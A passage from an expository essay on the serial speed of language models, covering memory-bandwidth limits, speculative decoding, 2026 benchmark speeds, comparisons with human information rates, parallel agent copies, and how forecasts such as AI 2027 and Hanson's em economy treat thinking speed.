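| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

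The first row is only for comparison, because the model wouldn't fit in one H100's memory. The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and beyond that the extra messages take more time than the extra chips save. The microcircuit simulation slowed down for the same reason when it moved from four IPUs to eight.

Clock rate doesn't appear in the formula, and the chip's arithmetic speed matters only if a provider processes so many requests together that arithmetic takes longer than reading memory. In a fuller version of the model, the fastest possible speed for Llama 3 70B is 105 tokens a second on the V100 and 152 on the H100. The H100's serial speed is thus 45 per cent higher, although its arithmetic throughput is roughly ten times the V100's.

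Larger models are slower, and their time per token grows roughly with the square root of their size. Erdil checked this against Google's measurements of three versions of its PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Their best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token, which many newer models don't. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token, and its predicted maximum is 215 tokens a second, compared with 122 for Llama 3.1 405B.

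Long conversations also slow text generation, because the model reads stored data for all the earlier text each time it produces a token. For Mistral Large 2, a text of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes of memory reads to every new token.

### Ways around the bottleneck

One remedy is faster memory. Groq, a chip company, keeps a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, which delivers up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100's. In independent tests from 2024, Erdil found that Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using NVIDIA chips. This roughly matches his formula, in which speed with the best number of chips grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B would need about 300 of them even at one byte per parameter.

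Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. Because these are already available to read, the large model can check them all in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the process repeats. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

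Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass, the small one takes 2, and the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80 per cent. Under Erdil's formula, a draft of five tokens yields on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens

These take 5 × 2 + 20 = 30 milliseconds, or about 9 milliseconds each, so the model writes 2.2 times as fast as before. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 per cent for models in the Llama family. At 80 per cent, he predicted that the technique would raise Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost.

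Diffusion language models change the order of the work more radically by starting with a whole block of blank or scrambled tokens and revising all of them together over several rounds. If 20 rounds were enough for 500 tokens, a 100-layer network would run 2,000 layers in sequence, instead of the 50,000 needed to generate the tokens one at a time. Each round takes more arithmetic than generating a single token, but a GPU has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity. Quality is harder to achieve because the model has to choose many words before their neighbours are settled.

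### Speeds in 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, measures how fast the models deliver tokens to an ordinary customer. The table gives some results from its *LLM Leaderboard* in autumn 2026. The score combines several tests of ability. The last column is the time a model takes to finish a 500-token answer, including any time spent reasoning first. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons.

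| Model | Score | Tokens per second | Seconds to a finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 89 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | 94 | 633 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 67 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | 50 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 235 | 282 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | 78 | 17 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 428 | 7 |
| Mercury 2.5 | none | 1,178 | 4 |
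| Celeris-1 | none | 1,581 | 1 |

The most capable models write 50 to 140 tokens a second, one to three times Erdil's figure for 2024. Mercury 2.5, from a company that specialises in diffusion models, is more than ten times as fast as most of them. But the fastest model with a score, Nemotron, scores 14, less than a quarter of the leaders' scores. Erdil described this tradeoff between speed and quality in 2024, noting that anyone can generate random tokens extremely quickly but better ones take longer.

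Providers could run many models faster than they do. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, reports 163 tokens a second for Qwen3.5 397B when the hardware serves only one request. Artificial Analysis lists the same model at 59 tokens a second. Serving many people at once is slower for each of them but much cheaper. Some companies charge extra for speed. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison calculated that Anthropic's fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price.

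### Words, bits and tokens

An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute, speaks about 150 and types about 50. A model producing 90 tokens a second writes about 68 words a second, 17 times as fast as people read, 27 times as fast as they speak and 81 times as fast as they type. These ratios are well below the 10,000-fold advantage that some forecasts assume.

They don't measure thinking, however, because people also think before and between words, and most of that never reaches the page. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to find a more general measure in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human performance at many tasks. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, they estimated how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, the choice of key counts, but pressing it harder doesn't, because the text stays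 the same. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English text carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. The rates for movement, perception and memory were also close to that.

Zheng and Meister suggest that better equipment would barely change this. They joke that a person typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might eventually communicate roughly as fast as someone talking on the telephone.

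Other neuroscientists have objected that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does, such as keeping the body upright and coordinating dozens of muscles. The definition excludes this work if it doesn't change the scored outcome. So 10 bits a second is a reasonable estimate of how fast people deliver the results of certain tasks, but not of how much their brains process.

By the same method, a model writing 90 tokens a second, at about four characters each, delivers 360 bits a second, 36 times the human rate. But this method doesn't measure how much thinking went into the output. A program printing random letters would deliver 4.7 bits per character, far more than a person typing English at the same speed, while a mathematician who spends a year deciding whether a conjecture is true may deliver one bit.

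Measuring speed in tokens has a similar problem, because models differ in how many they need for the same task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* measured 52 tokens a second for Astra and 79 for Sonnet 5, both at their highest reasoning settings. Its figures suggest that Astra used about 27,000 tokens per task and finished in 525 seconds, while Sonnet used about 118,000 and finished in 862. Astra therefore generated tokens a third more slowly but finished in 39 per cent less time, and it also scored higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in a separate index of coding ability.

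### Time to finish a task

Timing how long systems take to finish tasks to the same standard avoids these problems. By this measure, how long a model reasons can matter far more than how fast it writes. Claude Opus 5.5 writes 78 tokens a second at its lowest setting and 94 at its highest, but its time to a finished answer rises from 17 seconds to 633. At 94 tokens a second, the reasoning alone would come to nearly 59,000 tokens. The answer is only about 375 words, which an average typist could copy in seven and a half minutes, three minutes less than the model takes. But working out an answer is much harder than copying it, and a person might need hours for a hard question.

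The result also depends on how well the work must be done. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that a system that can't do a task at all is neither faster nor slower than one that can. For tasks that both could do, he estimated that the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than humans. Erdil replied that by this logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. As an example of a capable but slow machine, Erdil gave a 1997 chess program running on an ordinary computer, which he said could match the best players if it had vastly more time per move than they did. Another commenter doubted this, partly because personal computers of the time had so little memory.

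The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can handle is the time horizon, reported by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It does not measure the model's speed. A model that succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours has a ten-hour horizon, whether it spends ten minutes or two days on each.

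### Many copies at work

When a job finishes quickly, it can be hard to tell whether the workers were fast or there were many of them. One example is the rewriting of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't an independent source. But the translation does work. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

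Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to rewrite it. Claude took 11 days, about a thirty-third of that time. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and the first or another copy fixed them. During the translation stage, 64 copies worked at the same time.

At its peak, the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 for each of its 64 copies. At ten tokens per line, that is about 3.4 tokens of new code a second per copy. Fable 5.1, a slightly later version of the model Sumner used, writes 54 to 70 tokens a second, so each copy produced new code at only about a twentieth of the speed it could write. The copies presumably spent most of their time reading, reasoning and checking one another's work.

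An estimate of total hours makes the individual copies look even slower. If all 64 had worked nonstop for the full 11 days, they would have put in about 17,000 hours, compared with about 7,000 for four engineers working normal hours for a year. On these assumptions, Claude needed more than twice as many hours as people would have, but finished sooner because so many copies worked at once without stopping. The true number of hours may be much lower, since Sumner gives the figure of 64 only for the translation stage. His estimate of a year is also an untested guess.

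Translation suited this approach because the program had 1,448 files, and different copies could work on different ones. But the first attempt failed within about two minutes, when copies sharing one folder began undoing each other's changes. Sumner then banned the commands that caused this and later divided the copies among four folders.

Writing 535,496 lines at the peak rate would take about seven hours. The record of changes shows more than 750,000 new lines by 4 p.m. on the first day, but according to Sumner, none of the code worked when the copies first wrote it. Getting the program to compile and then pass its tests took most of the 11 days. That work is harder to divide, because fixing one error often reveals the next. Sumner also spent much of the time reading the results and changing the instructions, at human speed.

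## What forecasts make of the speed gap

A language model that writes 90 tokens a second is about 17 times as fast as a human reader. Forecasters have estimated much larger gaps for future machines: 30 times human speed for an AI programmer in 2027, 10,000 times for a mind on present-day chips, and up to a million times for a copied brain. Only the 10,000 figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons, while the other two depend mainly on the cost of fast hardware.

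### Ten thousand times human speed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. Part of their case is that such an AI could think very fast. They put transistors at billions of switches a second and the fastest neurons at 100 spikes a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, gives the full reasoning. Even if the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a chip would be 10,000 times as fast:

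10⁹ operations a second ÷ 1,000 operations per spike ÷ 100 spikes a second = 10,000

This is Bostrom's factor of ten million, reduced by 1,000 in case a spike does much more than one tick of a clock.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the result as a claim about what physics permits. They aren't predicting how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need, and they treat present-day transistors as a lower bound on what is possible. They begin with a deliberately naive model of the brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent. Transistors store which neurons are firing, and fixed wiring determines which ones fire next. That machine would run at transistor speed, but they doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and fixed wiring can't learn.

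Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 operations to cover some of what the naive model leaves out. They imagine a pulse whose strength changes 999 times along its route, with each change depending on the one before, so that no circuit could skip ahead. They consider this allowance very generous. But it covers only the message a spike carries, and a neuron also has to combine its inputs to determine whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares say scientists don't agree on how many transistors this would take. The two would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in series, because biology tends to compute in parallel.

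### Checking the numbers

The figure of 100 spikes a second is too low for the fastest neurons. The brain's upper limit of about 700 dependent steps a second is a better measure of its serial speed, and using it reduces the factor of 10,000 to about 1,400.

The other two numbers depend on what counts as a transistor operation. If it means a clock cycle, 1,000 operations take 0.55 microseconds on an H100. If it means one logic gate changing state, about 20 fit into each cycle, and 1,000 take 27 nanoseconds. Neither figure leaves much time for moving data, and a single message to a neighbouring chip takes about 1,450 cycles. A brain-sized network would need such messages because its synapses wouldn't fit in one chip's memory.

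| What one step includes | Steps per second | Multiple of 100 | Multiple of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logic gates in series | 37 million | 370,000 | 52,000 |
| 1,000 clock cycles | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 cycles and a message to a neighbouring chip | 750,000 | 7,500 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 cycles and a round trip through network cards | 40,000–60,000 | 400–600 | 57–86 |

Assuming enough hardware for every neuron to work at once, the machine is much faster than a brain in all four rows, but the size of its lead varies by a factor of about 900.

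The guess about the neuron's serial depth looks reasonable. The seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell needs about 20 million operations for each millisecond of the cell's activity, but most of them can run at the same time. Each layer multiplies its inputs by connection strengths and adds up the results. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes 20 rounds, so even if every layer had a million numbers to add, the whole network would need about 150 operations in series. At four cycles each, these would take about a third of a microsecond, 3,000 times as fast as the cell.

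Running 10¹¹ of these model neurons at that speed would take the arithmetic capacity of about six billion H100s. If a brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith thinks more likely, 10,000 times human speed would take about 10,000 H100s, provided that data always reached them without delay.

Heidelberg's BrainScaleS chips already run small networks of electronic neurons that operate 10,000 times faster than biological ones, so that speedup is physically possible, at least on a small scale.

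### Objections and replies

Readers of the book have argued about this calculation online. One called the inference from transistors invalid and denied that AI would think drastically faster than people. He or she also thought the brain was far more powerful than current AI, partly because it keeps learning while it thinks. Another participant pointed out that a more complicated synapse would need more arithmetic, but that a big enough machine could do it in parallel and lose little speed. The first reader eventually withdrew the objection and accepted that the argument pointed in the right direction.

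Someone else thought the withdrawal was a mistake. This critic argued that a spike reaching 1,000 synapses counts as at least 1,000 FLOPs, and that each FLOP takes many transistor operations, so the true number of transistor operations per spike is well over 1,000 and might be billions. The reply was that Yudkowsky and Soares are counting sequential steps, and that any number of transistors can work in each step. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates, or 20,000 transistors, but can finish in around eight clock cycles.

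The critic saw the point but noted how much hardware it would require. A GPU has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, so if each neuron may need thousands of transistors, a fast mind needs a large cluster of GPUs. The critic doubted that one such mind could outwit human society. On this reading, the argument describes the fastest machine anyone could build at any price, so it can be correct without being much help in predicting the machines people will be able to afford.

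Another objection was that computers spend more time moving data than computing. Wires do carry signals much faster than nerves, as defenders of the argument can point out, but distance explains very little of the delay between chips. A message takes 0.79 microseconds to pass between neighbouring GPUs, long enough for light to travel more than 200 metres.

### What it costs to run a mind faster

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson argues that the hardware cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth to a million times human speed. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would then cost about 1,000 times as much per hour as one running at human speed, but about the same per thought.

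AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains why the rule fails for very slow ems. Doubling an em's speed takes twice as much computing hardware but the same amount of memory, since the contents of the brain don't change. Slowing an em down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. At a millionth, an em would need eleven and a half days to do one second of human thinking.

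This limit would be very different on present-day GPUs. Storing a brain's synapses would fill the memory of at least 1,250 H100s, which together might have enough computing power to run the em at more than 1,000 times human speed. Running it more slowly would save its owner nothing, because it would still need as many GPUs for memory. Cheaper storage such as disks would lower the limit, if the em ran slowly enough for the disks to keep up.

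Fast ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals between them take less time than their reactions. A person reacts in about 250 milliseconds, and an em at 1,000 times human speed would react in a quarter of a millisecond. In that time light can reach a point 37 kilometres away and return. At a million times human speed, the distance is 37 metres. Fast ems would also find a human-sized body too slow, and Hanson calculates that an em at 1,000 times human speed would need a body about a millimetre tall. He expects most ems to run within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. They might slow down later, as their cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

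Existing simulators don't support the rule that cost rises only in proportion to speed. Doubling the number of IPUs made the cortical microcircuit simulation run more slowly, so at that point spending more on chips of the same kind would not have made it faster.

### Speed and copies in *AI 2027*

Language models also become more expensive per token as they get faster. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies on a calculation of this kind. In its story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of the model Agent-3, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times normal speed. Later that year it runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed.

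The scenario puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, two and a half times reading speed. The leading models of autumn 2026 generate 50 to 140 tokens a second, about 4 to 10 times that thinking speed.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out the speeds from memory bandwidth, and the clock rate doesn't come into it. It assumes a chip designed for running AI models that can read 720 terabytes a second, 200 times as much as an H100, and a model whose parameters take up 5 terabytes. OpenBrain could use 1,000 of these chips in two ways:

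- Each chip runs the model separately and serves 440 copies at once. Producing one token for each copy means reading 16 terabytes, so every copy writes 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second. There are 440,000 copies.
- Each group of ten chips shares one set of parameters and serves only ten copies. Producing one token for each means reading 5.3 terabytes, so every copy writes about 7,200 ÷ 5.3, or roughly 1,350, tokens a second. There are 1,000 copies.

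The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but uses 440 times as much hardware per copy. Total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Under Hanson's rule, 30 times the speed would need only 30 times the hardware.

The figure of 1,350 tokens a second also assumes that messages between the ten chips cause no delay. For the forecast's 250-layer model, Erdil's simple formula gives 4.3 milliseconds per token for exchanging results among the chips, which would reduce the speed to about 200 tokens a second. Better links between chips could recover some of the lost speed.

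The forecast assumes a compromise between the two arrangements, averaging around 20 times human thinking speed, which is a little slower than in the story.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | Rate of AI research progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 4 times normal |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 times |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 50 times |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 times |

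Over the year, the number of copies doubles and their speed nearly doubles, so total output rises less than fourfold, while the rate of progress rises 500-fold. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from the assumption that the AIs become much better researchers, and very little from faster thinking. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since become less confident about the dates, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for an AI that matches the best programmers by a year and a half.

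### Why training forecasts ignore clock rate

Other forecasts start from the total computation needed to train a powerful AI, and this doesn't depend on speed at all. The clearest example is the "lifetime anchor" of Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It assumes that training an AI takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

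Training at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, takes 10²⁴ operations. A machine that ran the same process ten times as fast, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, would finish in about three years, but the total would still be 10²⁴. Cotra keeps running speed out of the calculation by counting in "subjective seconds", each of which is the amount of experience that a person would have in one second. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of their peak could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and chips with half the clock rate and twice as many arithmetic units would take just as long.

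Cotra didn't think 10²⁴ would be enough, because AI systems learned far less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She raised the median for this anchor 1,000-fold, somewhat arbitrarily, to 10²⁷. She was sceptical even of that figure, because it implied a good chance that a company could already have trained a world-changing AI for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had. One critic replied that no company could have bought such an AI at any price, because nobody had yet discovered how the brain learns.

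Speed matters if the training has to happen in order. If a model must practise a task that takes a person a year, each attempt takes a year at human speed, but about nine hours at 1,000 times that speed. Cotra expected this kind of training to be practical only if the model ran at thousands of steps a second. Many copies could practise at the same time and pool what they learned, but some lessons depend on earlier ones, and nobody knows how much time parallel practice would save.

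The lifetime anchor is now mainly of historical interest. *AI 2027* puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the unadjusted anchor, and GPT-4 didn't transform the economy. Forecasters now rely more on trends in AI itself. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) extrapolates computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy, and *AI 2027* also extends METR's time horizons. Neither method depends on how fast neurons fire. However, Epoch AI lists the automation of AI research among the things that could push progress off its current trend, and the speed of thought might matter there.

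### Waiting for experiments and people

An experiment that runs for a month seems to last two and a half years to an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, and more than 800 years to one that thinks 10,000 times as fast. Faster thinking can help the AI choose a better experiment, but running it would still take a month.

*AI 2027* makes some allowance for this. Its 200,000 AI programmers speed up the discovery of better algorithms only fourfold, because writing code is only part of the work. Even when algorithmic progress reaches ten times its normal rate, overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because half of it normally comes from adding computing power, which still grows at the old rate. OpenBrain spends 25 per cent of its computing power on experiments and only 6 per cent on running the AI researchers. The *Compute Forecast* keeps the share for researchers low because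 running more of them would leave too little computing power for their experiments.

Critics of the scenario think this still understates the problem. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that its defenders expect smarter researchers to get more out of the same chips. The sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips. Better judgment about which experiments to run could reduce the number needed, but we can only guess by how much.

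People can also be a bottleneck, and programming now provides good evidence of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for approval. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Over the last nine months of that period, spending on the company's main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

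AI may not explain all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools. To allow for company-wide trends, they also tracked coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46 times, but even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was significant at the 5 per cent level.

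The extra code still needed checking. The company's total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while software reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to approval.

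The company therefore eased the human bottleneck partly by removing people from the process. He and his colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, but their measures, such as how often developers undid a change, would miss many defects and long-term problems. The company also set no limit on spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, from the first line of code to the finished product. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and saved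 2.8 times as many sets of changes, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For a single stage in which both count equally, the standard formula gives

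output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both contributions start at 1, output rises by 21 per cent when the AI's contribution doubles and by 26 per cent when it grows 10,000-fold. The equal weights are only for illustration. The limit holds only while people keep doing the second stage, and would not apply to an AI that could also review and release software.

The estimates have other weaknesses. The developers weren't assigned to tools at random, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because AI tools may write longer programs.

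Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find and adopt them, and the data can't show which.
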